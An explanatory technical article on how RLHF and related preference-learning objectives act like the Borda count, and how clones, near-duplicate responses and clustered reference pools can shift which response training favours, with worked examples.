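# Clone dependence and strategic manipulation of Borda-style preference targets

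## What is a Borda-style preference target?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements by people, called annotators, about which of two responses is better. Developers rely on it because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, while most people can read two answers and pick one. Each judgement is recorded as a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the one they rejected.

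In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning, developers first use the recorded choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response one number. They then train the policy, the language model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, to score well on the reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

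A Borda-style preference target is any training objective that ranks responses by their Borda score, directly or through a fitted reward. Scoring each response with a single number works when annotators agree. When they disagree, the training objective determines how much weight each side gets, so it acts as a voting rule. The standard objectives come close to the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this link for RLHF with annotators who disagree. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat it as the leading example of a voting rule that enters a machine-learning system without its designers' intent.

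### The Borda score

For a given prompt, P(y ≻ c) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y to response c. This probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even if every annotator has a fixed and consistent ranking, because annotators disagree with each other and the reward model has no information about who answered.

A response also needs rivals. The reference pool, written μ, is the distribution from which those rivals come. Developers commonly sample several responses from a model and show them to annotators in pairs, so the pool is in effect whatever that model tends to write. The Borda score averages the response's win probability over the pool:

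S(y) = Σ_c μ(c) · P(y ≻ c), with P(y ≻ y) = ½.

S(y) is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random response from the pool. The one-half covers the case where the random response is y itself, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) counts as a tie worth half a win.

In Borda's original rule, each voter ranks all the candidates. With m candidates, a ballot gives m − 1 points to the candidate in first place, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. A candidate therefore gets one point for each comparison it wins against a rival on that ballot. If the pool contains m responses in equal shares, then S(y) = (average points per ballot + ½) / m, so S and Borda's points put the responses in the same order.

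For example, suppose four groups of annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, as follows.

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | B | C |
| 10% | B | A | C |
| 20% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 70 to 30 because the 45% and 25% groups rank A above B. A beats C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 75 to 25. The scores below assume a uniform pool, in which each response has a share of one third.

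| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average points per ballot | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.583 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.517 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.400 |

A has the highest Borda score. It is also the Condorcet winner, meaning the response that a majority prefers to each other response. The Borda and Condorcet winners can differ, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with an example of five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five rank it first, but red has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. They propose training toward a maximal lottery instead, which is a probability distribution over responses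 that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise majority comparisons. When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response.

Borda scores ignore how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for a uniform pool, S(y) equals the average over annotators of the share of the pool that each of them places below y. An annotator who finds y slightly better than the rest therefore contributes as much as one who finds it vastly better. They give the example of a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training steers the assistant away from mentioning it. The minority loses far more by this than the majority gains, but comparisons don't record the difference. Halpern and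 colleagues describe a related effect, in which Borda favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and the rest reject. Critics complain that this gives bland answers an advantage.

### The reward-model route

RLHF ordinarily fits its reward model under the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

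P(y ≻ c) = σ(r(y) − r(c)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators behave as the model assumes, the fit recovers the true probabilities with enough data.

A mixed population can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, as the three-response example does. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 7 to 1 for A over C, or 87.5%. The actual figure is 55%. No set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, so the fit has to compromise.

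The compromise follows the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for an arbitrary pool: if r minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over pairs drawn independently from μ, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when S(y) > S(y′), for any two responses in the pool. They trace the central identity back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The proof takes a few lines. With unlimited data the loss is

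L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_c μ(y) μ(c) P(y ≻ c) log σ(r(y) − r(c)).

Its derivative with respect to the reward of one response, r(y), is

μ(y) · Σ_c μ(c) · (σ(r(y) − r(c)) − P(y ≻ c)).

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every y. Dividing by μ(y) and moving one term across gives

Σ_c μ(c) σ(r(y) − r(c)) = Σ_c μ(c) P(y ≻ c) = S(y).

So the fitted model predicts each response's average win rate against the pool exactly, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. Define f(t) = Σ_c μ(c) σ(t − r(c)). This function is the same for all responses, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. The identity then becomes S(y) = f(r(y)), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

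With a uniform pool and C's reward set to 0, solving these equations for the example gives rewards of about 0.76 for A and 0.48 for B. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 62% and A beats C 68%. Each prediction is off from the true figure by 13 percentage points. The errors cancel when averaged over each response's comparisons, and the ranking A, B, C matches the Borda scores.

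The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the loss contains the true P(y ≻ c) for every pair in the pool, and a reward that can be set independently for each response. Real datasets hold a sparse sample of pairs, often with one label each. A real reward model is a neural network whose parameters all responses share, so changing the reward of one response changes others too. This can cause serious errors. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and co-workers in which a reward model that is linear in fixed features ranks a response below another that every annotator considers worse, which never happens with the Borda count.

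When annotators are unanimous, the best-fitting rewards may grow without bound. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution, and show that the rewards still order responses by Borda score. Many pipelines take a majority vote among annotators for each pair before fitting and discard how the votes were split. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting rewards to such labels leads to the Copeland rule rather than Borda, ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win.

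Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a deliberately simple experiment where the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values a number below 0.8 at face value. From 0.8 upwards, half of the population values a number at double and the other half at nothing, so the average value keeps rising smoothly. The Borda score, by definition, drops from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score rather than the average value. This is a good check on the mathematics, but a one-dimensional experiment cannot show how closely a large reward model trained on sparse data tracks the Borda score.

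### The win-rate route

A second kind of method works on the Borda score without any detour through rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, at Google DeepMind, proposed to choose the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y) S(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The sum is the policy's win rate, the probability that an annotator prefers a response from the policy to one from the pool. In the penalty, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The number τ is the regularisation strength, and a smaller τ lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its win rate. Identity preference optimisation is a method for optimising this objective from recorded comparisons.

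The solution has a closed form. Suppose that training may adjust the probability of every response freely, as long as the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the gain from moving a little more probability onto a response must be the same for all responses. That gain is S(y) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant, and solving for π(y) yields

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(S(y)/τ).

The target multiplies each response's starting probability, π_ref, by a factor that grows with its Borda score, S. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, value this form because it separates the pool from the starting model, which are often conflated in practice. The pool affects the target only through S, and the starting model only through π_ref, even when the same language model has supplied both.

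In the three-response example, suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability. With τ = 1, training barely changes the policy, giving A 36%, B 34% and C 30%. With τ = 0.05 the split is 78%, 20% and 2%, and with τ = 0.01 A gets 99.9%. A small enough τ therefore turns a modest lead in score into near-certainty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes the same limit for RLHF with Bradley–Terry rewards, where all the probability moves to the response with the highest Borda score as the constraint relaxes.

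The starting model can delay this until τ is small, because the score determines only how much each probability grows from its starting value. A model that began with 60% on B and 20% on each of the others would still put 61% on B at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.05, A would lead B by 55% to 44%.

Both routes rank responses in the same order by how much training raises their probability, but they can change the policy by very different amounts. RLHF uses the fitted reward r(y) in the exponent instead of S(y), and rewards have no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a case where annotators always prefer one response to another. The reward gap under Bradley–Terry is then infinite, and the weaker response ends at probability zero whatever the value of τ. A Borda score lies between 0 and 1, so training under the win-rate objective can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/τ).

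Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward, so under the same idealisations the theorem applies to it as it does to RLHF.

### When the choice of pool matters

S is defined using a pool, but for some populations the pool does not affect the ranking. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, a response with a higher reward wins more often against any rival, and hence against any pool. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows more generally that, under this assumption, a family of win-rate objectives shares one optimal solution, which maximises the win rate against every possible reference distribution.

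Chen and colleagues show that a weaker condition, which they call strong transitivity, is enough. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ordered so that, for any i above j above k, the preference for i over k is at least as strong as both the preference for i over j and the preference for j over k. They prove that the regularised solution, with a uniform starting model, then keeps this order under every pool.

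The example fails this test. A comfortably beats B, but 75% prefer B to C and only 55% prefer A to C, so the relative scores of A and B depend on how much of the pool consists of C. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any pool fixed in advance, some set of preferences has a Condorcet winner that the regularised solution does not make the single most probable response.

### Two properties that the Borda count lacks

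Voting theorists judge a rule partly by whether irrelevant changes to the list of candidates can affect the result, and partly by whether voters can get an outcome they prefer by answering dishonestly. Each concern has a corresponding property in preference learning.

A clone is a response that every annotator ranks directly next to an existing one. Independence of clones requires that adding clones of a response not change which of the other responses can win, or whether some version of the cloned response wins.

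Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but generated text also contains near-duplicates, such as a paraphrase or the same explanation in a different order, which are harder to handle. A near-duplicate is so close to an existing response that annotators value the two almost equally. Halpern and colleagues, following Procaccia and co-workers, give a version of the requirement for this case. For every tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that, when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward changes by more than δ.

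A misreport is a label that an annotator gives to change the result and that differs from their real preference. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever do better by misreporting, whatever labels the others give. An and Du state the corresponding condition for auctions and measure departures from it as regret, the most that a participant could gain by a false report. A strategyproof rule has zero regret everywhere. A common misreport in elections is burying, which means ranking a strong rival below a weak candidate to lower the rival's score.

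Under the Borda count, near-duplicates in the pool can change which response wins, and annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Researchers who study elections have long known about both problems. The Bradley–Terry theorem implies that reward models have the same problems to the extent that real training resembles the idealised fit.

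## Why can adding near-duplicates change which response wins?

A Borda score is an average over the reference pool, so adding near-duplicates changes the mix of the pool and can change a response's score even if annotators' preferences stay the same. Whether the winner also changes depends on where annotators rank the duplicated response relative to the leading ones.

### Tideman's criterion

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) gives the standard definition of the problem. At 12, Tideman ran for class treasurer against Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split her support. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The class used plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate. The Borda count has the opposite problem, because a candidate gains on its rivals when the ballot also includes someone every voter ranks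 immediately below it.

Tideman defines a set of clones as a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, where no voter ranks an outsider between two members or ties an outsider with a member. Voters may rank the clones in any order relative to one another. His independence of clones criterion requires that removing one clone from the ballot not change whether a given outsider wins, or whether some member of the clone set wins.

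The Borda count fails this test, and Tideman's counterexample shows how far the damage can spread. It has 48 voters and five candidates.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

Every voter ranks v next to w and y next to z, so each pair is a clone set. Tideman shows that y wins the full election, but x would win if w withdrew. The presence of w therefore changes which of two candidates outside its clone set wins. If z withdrew as well, a third candidate would win, as the scores S for the three pools show.

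| Pool (equal shares) | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, x, y | **0.514** | | 0.493 | 0.493 | |
| v, x, y, z | 0.474 | | **0.536** | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| v, w, x, y, z | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.492 | **0.529** | 0.521 |

The majorities here form a cycle: v beats x by 33 to 15, x beats y by 32 to 16, and y beats v by 31 to 17. Adding a clone helps the candidate that beats the original. Adding z, a clone of y, therefore helps x, and adding w, a clone of v, helps y.

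### How extra weight in the pool moves the scores

Suppose that a share ε of the pool moves to a response c, drawn proportionally from everything already there. The new score of any response y is

S′(y) = (1 − ε) · S(y) + ε · P(y ≻ c).

Subtracting the score of one response, b, from that of another, a, gives the new gap:

S′(a) − S′(b) = (1 − ε) · [S(a) − S(b)] + ε · [P(a ≻ c) − P(b ≻ c)].

The old gap shrinks a little, and the difference between how a and b fare against c takes up the slack. Let g be a's original lead, S(a) − S(b), and let h be b's advantage against c, P(b ≻ c) − P(a ≻ c). If h is zero or negative, a stays ahead however much weight c receives, short of the entire pool. If h is positive, the order reverses once

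ε > g / (g + h).

The condition simplifies when the pool starts with m responses in equal shares and then gains k copies of c that annotators cannot tell from the original. Then ε = k/(m + k), and b overtakes a when k · h > m · g, where m · g is a's lead in average Borda points per ballot.

In the three-response example from the previous section, A leads B by 0.20 points per ballot. B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, so h is also 0.20. Adding one indifferent copy of C, one that every annotator ties with C, should therefore cancel A's lead exactly, and adding two should reverse it.

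| Pool | S(A) | S(B) | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.583 | 0.517 | 0.400 |
| with one indifferent copy of C | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| with two indifferent copies of C | 0.570 | 0.610 | 0.440 |

B now wins, although 70% of annotators prefer A to B and A is still the Condorcet winner. C remains in last place throughout.

The reversal also appears in the trained model. With C's reward fixed at 0, adding the copies changes the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward from 0.76 to about 0.54 for A and from 0.48 to about 0.70 for B. The new reward model predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, when the true figure is 30%. Under the win-rate objective with τ = 0.01, a model that starts with equal probability on the three responses would end with 99.9% on A without the copies and 98% on B with them.

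Adding copies of C helps B because more annotators rank B above C above A than rank A above C above B. The difference between these two shares is h. Annotators who place C above both A and B, or below both, don't affect h because they treat A and B alike against C. In the example, 20% rank B, C, A and nobody ranks A, C, B. On the ballots of these 20%, each copy of C adds a point to B's margin over A. The 70% who prefer A always rank it directly above B, so each of their ballots gives A a one-point lead however many copies are added. With three versions of C in the pool, B's supporters contribute 0.20 × 4 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.90 points and A's contribute 0.70.

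Adding one copy of C eliminates the 0.28 gap between the rewards of A and B, so at least one of those rewards must move by 0.14 or more, even if the copy is perfect. The near-duplicate version of clone independence, which allows rewards to move only within a set tolerance, therefore fails for any tolerance below 0.14, however similar the copy is to C.

### Copies that help their own original

In the example above, copies of C changed the order of A and B, while C gained little. A copy can also lift its own original through a different mechanism, often called teaming, which depends on annotators preferring the original to the copy.

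Suppose the pool holds only A and B, and 60% of annotators prefer A. With equal shares, S(A) is 0.55 and S(B) is 0.45. Suppose we then add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, such as the same answer with a clumsy last sentence.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against the copy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.633 |
| Copy of B | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.300 |

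Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and an inferior copy of B is added to the pool. B now wins under Borda scoring, because it beats the copy every time and A beats the copy only 60% of the time. Larger majorities take more copies to overturn. If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, and the pool starts with equal shares of the two, B overtakes A once inferior copies of B make up more than 2p − 1 of the pool. That threshold is 20% for a 60–40 majority and 80% for a 90–10 majority. If the pool starts with one A and one B, passing the 80% threshold takes nine copies.

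Adding copies can reverse a contest between two responses only if annotators can tell a copy from its original. If the pool contains only A, B and exact copies of either, the gap S(A) − S(B) equals P(A ≻ B) − ½, whatever share of the pool each takes up. In the 60–40 example, adding an exact copy of B raises A's score to 0.567 and B's to 0.467, so the gap stays at 0.10.

Most real copies will fall somewhere in between. If annotators prefer B to its copy with probability q, each copy helps B against A only when q is greater than p, that is, when annotators prefer B to its copy more consistently than they prefer A to B. With k such copies, B overtakes A when k · (q − p) > 2p − 1. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) gives an example in which a Blue party runs two candidates against one Red candidate. The Red voters split their lower rankings evenly between the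 two Blues, while the Blue voters all favour the same one. A 60–40 Red majority then wins by 220 points to 210, but a 54–46 majority loses.

The size of the teaming effect from near-duplicates therefore depends on how q changes as the responses get closer. Under Bradley–Terry, q approaches one half as the rewards converge, and the teaming effect disappears. If annotators can reliably spot a small flaw, q stays near 1 however slight the flaw is, because a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. The reweighting of other responses persists even when the copies are perfect.

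Under plurality, a copy takes votes from the original instead of helping it. In the three-response example, 45% of annotators rank A first, 30% rank B first and 25% rank C first. If an equally good copy of A enters and A's supporters divide evenly, each version gets 22.5% and B wins. Under Borda, the same copy widens A's lead over B from 0.067 to 0.10.

### When the order is safe

Some pairs of responses keep their order whatever the pool contains. If P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(b ≻ c) for every response c that could enter the pool, then no reweighting puts b ahead of a. The proof is one line:

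S(a) − S(b) = Σ_c μ(c) · [P(a ≻ c) − P(b ≻ c)].

The brackets and the shares μ(c) are all nonnegative, so the sum is too. Conversely, if b does better than a against even one response, a pool with enough weight on that response puts b ahead. The condition includes c = a and c = b, so a must at least tie b head to head.

The condition has to hold for every response that could enter the pool, including those not yet in it. In the 60–40 contest, A does at least as well as B against both original responses, so no reweighting of those two can reverse the order. But B does better than A against the inferior copy of B, so adding that copy can reverse it. Checking the condition on the current pool therefore doesn't show whether it will hold after later additions.

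If a single Bradley–Terry model is correct, every pair meets the condition, whichever near-duplicates someone adds. The same is true of any model in which a response's chance of winning rises with a single quality score. Strong transitivity, the weaker condition that Chen and colleagues use, amounts to requiring every pair in the ranking to be safe.

Unanimity also prevents a reversal. If every annotator prefers a to b, nobody can rank b above c above a, so h is never positive. A reversal therefore requires annotators to disagree about a and b, or to make choices that no single quality score can describe.

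Adding near-duplicates can change the winner even when annotators share the same values. Suppose that a is slightly better than b but written in a different format, and c is a copy of b with an error in it. Annotators comparing b with c spot the error easily and choose b 95% of the time. When they compare a with c, the difference in format distracts them and they choose a only 80% of the time. They prefer a to b by 60 to 40. In a pool with equal shares of the three, a has a higher Borda score than b, 0.633 to 0.617. After we add a copy of c that annotators judge the same way as c, b has the higher score, 0.700 to 0.675.

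The reward model can also cause the change. A network that cannot fit every comparison will fit the common ones best, so adding near-duplicates changes which errors it makes, even if annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

### What deliberate cloning can achieve

Tideman treated clones as a nuisance that a good rule should withstand. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) studies a campaign manager who uses them to help a particular candidate win. The manager may replace any candidate with a block of clones. Each voter ranks the block where the original stood, but the manager cannot control how voters order the clones inside it. The manager succeeds if any clone of the favoured candidate wins or ties for first place.

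Under Borda, some cloning plan provably succeeds for at least one ordering of the clones whenever the favoured candidate is Pareto undominated, which means that for each rival at least one voter prefers the candidate to that rival. The proof also gives the minimum number of extra copies. To catch a higher-scoring rival, the candidate needs as many extra copies as its deficit in points divided by the number of voters who prefer it to that rival, rounded up. The largest of these numbers across all such rivals is the minimum. The construction, called teaming, has all voters rank the copies in the same order, so each extra copy gains the top copy one point on a rival from every voter who prefers it to that rival.

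With 100 annotators, the three-response example gives A 125 points, B 105 and C 70. If every annotator ranks each added copy of C directly below C, each copy narrows C's gap to another response by the number of annotators who prefer C to that response. C trails A by 55 points and gains 45 per copy, and it trails B by 35 points and gains 25 per copy, so it needs two copies to pass either one. With two copies, the scores are 0.640 for C, 0.610 for B and 0.570 for A. C wins even though a majority prefers A to C and a majority prefers B to C. If annotators are instead indifferent between C and its two copies, B wins.

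The Pareto condition gives little protection in preference learning. There are many annotators and their labels are noisy, so almost any response will have a few supporters against any given rival. The number of copies needed to change the winner is a stronger barrier, since it is inversely proportional to that support.

A manager who wants c to win however voters order the clones faces a harder problem. Suppose half the voters order the copies of c one way and the other half the opposite way. Each additional copy then gives every version of c a point from half the voters, and gives each rival a point from every voter who prefers that rival to c. So c gains only on rivals that it beats head to head. Elkind and colleagues show that this even split is the worst case for the manager, and that random ordering produces roughly the same result. For an even number of voters, they prove that cloning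 c alone is certain to work exactly when c beats every higher-scoring rival head to head and some number of copies is enough to pass those rivals without letting a lower-scoring candidate that beats c overtake it.

This confirms the result for indifferent copies above and limits what an interested party can gain by flooding a pool with paraphrases of its favourite answer. If annotators cannot tell the paraphrases apart, adding them helps the answer only against rivals it would already beat head to head.

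Cloning a third candidate can make a manipulator's favourite win when cloning the favourite itself cannot guarantee a win. In one example, the favourite is c, three voters rank a, c, b, d and one ranks d, c, b, a. Candidate a wins by 9 points to c's 8. Replacing b with three clones gives a 15 points and c 16, whatever order the voters give the clones. Each extra clone adds a point to both a and c from each of the first three voters, who rank b below both, but adds a point only to c from the fourth, who ranks b between c and a. Cloning c instead cannot guarantee that a version of c wins. If the voters' rankings of the copies divide the points evenly among them, k extra copies leave each version of c with 8 + 2k points and a with 9 + 3k.

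Under plurality, the manager instead clones the strong rivals to divide their votes. Any candidate with at least one first-place vote can then win with probability as close to 1 as the manager likes, though never with certainty, because voters might all favour the same clone.

Finding the cheapest cloning plan under Borda can be hard. If every copy costs the same and the manager needs only one favourable ordering, the calculation is quick. When costs differ between candidates, Elkind and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The result concerns the hardest cases and is little guide to typical ones, and it doesn't matter to someone who doesn't need the cheapest plan.

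### Is sensitivity to clones a defect?

In *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, Dummett (1998) accepted that adding an option directly below a favoured one can change the winner, though he thought deliberate use of this "not greatly to be feared". He blamed Borda's rule for treating every step in a voter's ranking as equally large. In his view, this penalises dissimilarity, because an option with a close imitation just below it gains a full point for a difference that hardly matters to anyone. His corrected scores, which adjust the steps for similarity, often but not always undo the effect, and he questioned whether undoing it altogether would be desirable.

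Dummett's hesitation makes sense given why he favoured the Borda count. In Fara and Salles's *An Interview with Michael Dummett*, he describes the distance between two options on a voter's ranking as a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Maskin defends the count on similar grounds in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it rules out any sensitivity to how strong preferences are. He proposes a weaker condition and shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it together with several other axioms.

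The dispute depends on whether the options in between are really different. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, imagines an election with ten candidates in which 50.0001% of voters rank them in order from x1 to x10. The rest rank x2 to x10 in the same order but put x1 last. A majority prefers x1 to every other candidate, but Salles finds it obvious that x2 is best. Borda also ranks x2 above x1, giving x2 about 8.5 points per ballot and x1 about 4.5.

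Every voter ranks x2 to x10 together, so these nine candidates are clones by Tideman's definition. Removing x3 to x10 leaves x1 with a majority over x2, so a clone-independent rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates must elect x1. If the nine are substantially different people, Salles has a good case, because almost half of the electorate prefers any of them to x1. If x3 to x10 are rewordings of x2, the contest is an almost even split between two options, and Borda's large margin comes from the duplicates. The ballots are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish them. A remedy that tries to keep Borda's sensitivity to intensity therefore needs some information about how similar the responses are.

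Whether Dummett was right to be relaxed about deliberate cloning depends on how easily people can produce new options. According to Crooked Timber, two parties under Borda would keep adding candidates against each other unless someone restricted who may stand. In ordinary elections, it may be hard to find a plausible candidate who is willing to copy another's platform. In *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer think the problem is more serious when the options are plans. In their example, a robot can cross a stream in rain boots or walk to a bridge. If "left boot first" and "right boot first" are listed as separate plans, one option has become two without anyone intending to manipulate the vote. A language model that answers the same prompt several times routinely produces variants like these. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer also prove that no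 non-trivial scoring rule is independent of clones, so changing the points for each rank would not solve the problem.

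## What happens when the reference samples cluster around one style?

Like the clone examples so far, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) counts candidates. It scores a response by its average win rate over m alternatives, each with weight 1/m, so each added paraphrase gives its style more weight. A style here means a group of responses that annotators value almost equally. In a pool sampled from a language model, having more possible wordings doesn't necessarily give a style more weight. The probabilities of all the texts the model could write add up to one, so a style with a thousand possible wordings can have the same total probability as a style with only one.

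### Splitting a style and adding to it

Suppose that C's share of the pool, μ(C), is split among paraphrases c₁, c₂ and so on, and that annotators treat the paraphrases alike. Then P(y ≻ cᵢ) equals P(y ≻ C) for every response y, and

Σᵢ μ(cᵢ) · P(y ≻ cᵢ) = μ(C) · P(y ≻ C).

If paraphrases of C split its share of the reference samples, the C style contributes the same amount to y's score as before. So no Borda score changes, and each paraphrase gets the score that C had. In the three-response example with equal shares, A keeps its lead even if a thousand paraphrases split C's one third. If a developer instead listed the thousand paraphrases alongside A and B with equal weights, the C style would make up 99.8% of the pool.

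Annotators may prefer some paraphrases to others, but a fixed share limits how much this matters. Even if everyone always chose the best-worded version of C over the rest, its score would rise by less than half of the style's share, which is 0.167 here, so it would stay below 0.567 and A would still win. In the previous section, two inferior copies were enough to put C ahead of A because each copy increased C's total weight.

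The scores change when a style gains probability, at the rate given by the reweighting formula in the previous section. The target therefore depends on how often the pool produces a style, not on how many strings express it.

Developers can end up counting distinct responses by accident when they clean their data. Suppose a sample of 30 responses contains ten each of styles A, B and C. The A and B responses are short and always worded identically, while the ten C responses all differ slightly. A developer who deletes exact repeats keeps one A, one B and ten Cs. C's share rises from a third to 83%, and B overtakes A, with a score of 0.692 to A's 0.558. Merging exact copies is harmless only if the developer records how often each one occurred.

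Some training objectives do depend on the number of equivalent strings. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) analyses inclusive learning, a method that uses the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward and aims to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. In the paper's example, 60% of people prefer one kind of message, which has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer a second kind. Fitting the pairwise choices makes each string of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each string of the second. If the second kind has n wordings, the first kind gets a total probability of 15/(15 + n), which is 60% when n is 10, as intended, but 13% when n is 100. Long answers can be reworded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers. The win-rate objective avoids this problem because it multiplies the probabilities of all equivalent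 strings by the same factor.

### How a crowded pool changes the trained policy

Only the pool changes in the table below. The starting model π_ref always gives each of the three responses probability one third, and the regularisation strength τ is always 0.1.

| Pool (A/B/C) | S(A) | S(B) | S(C) | Policy after training (A/B/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares | 0.583 | 0.517 | 0.400 | 60% / 31% / 10% |
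| 60/20/20 | 0.550 | 0.430 | 0.420 | 64% / 19% / 17% |
| 20/60/20 | 0.630 | 0.510 | 0.340 | 74% / 22% / 4% |
| 20/20/60 | 0.570 | 0.610 | 0.440 | 36% / 54% / 10% |

When the reference pool clusters around C, the policy's probability on B rises from 31% to 54% and its probability on A falls from 60% to 36%, while C stays at about 10%. B gains because it beats C 75% of the time, while A beats C 55% of the time. A and B tie when C makes up half the pool. If C filled almost the whole pool, the policy would put 82% on B, 11% on A and 7% on C.

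Crowding does little to help the crowded style because more of its comparisons are with itself, and each of those counts as one half. This moves its score toward 0.5. In the second row, A's score drops from 0.583 to 0.550 as its share of the pool rises. A still gains a little probability because B's score drops further, and C gains the most because it does better against A than B does.

The change is larger with a reward model. With the same τ, a policy trained on Bradley–Terry rewards would go from 94% on A with equal shares to 84% on B with the 20/20/60 pool.

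In practice, the same language model often supplies both the pool and the starting policy. If the starting model also wrote C 60% of the time, the trained policy would write A 30% of the time, B 45% and C 25%. C's share is larger here because of its higher starting probability, though training still cuts that probability by more than half. A crowded style can remain common after training even with the lowest score.

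### How strongly do model outputs cluster?

Sampling from several models does not guarantee a varied pool. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how alike model outputs are on questions with no single right answer. They took 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models. They measured the similarity of two responses as the cosine between their embeddings, which are vectors produced by a separate model. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

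Those figures make clustering look stronger than it is. Random pairs of responses to different queries score only 0.1 to 0.2, but responses to the same query share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses responses that Jiang and colleagues shared. Pairs that answer the same query with different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of same-query pairs in general score above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some clustering remains, at two to three times the rate that the shared query explains, but a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two responses are clones in the voting sense. One might compare time to a river and the other to a thief, and annotators might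 care about that difference.

For a Borda-style target, the most useful measurement is each idea's share of the pool. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. In 80.5% of them, it was a river. In 2,150 responses from the 43 models in the earlier study's data, the figure was 90.2%. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, river and weaver, but weaving metaphors made up only 3.3% of those responses. Both pools have one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones.

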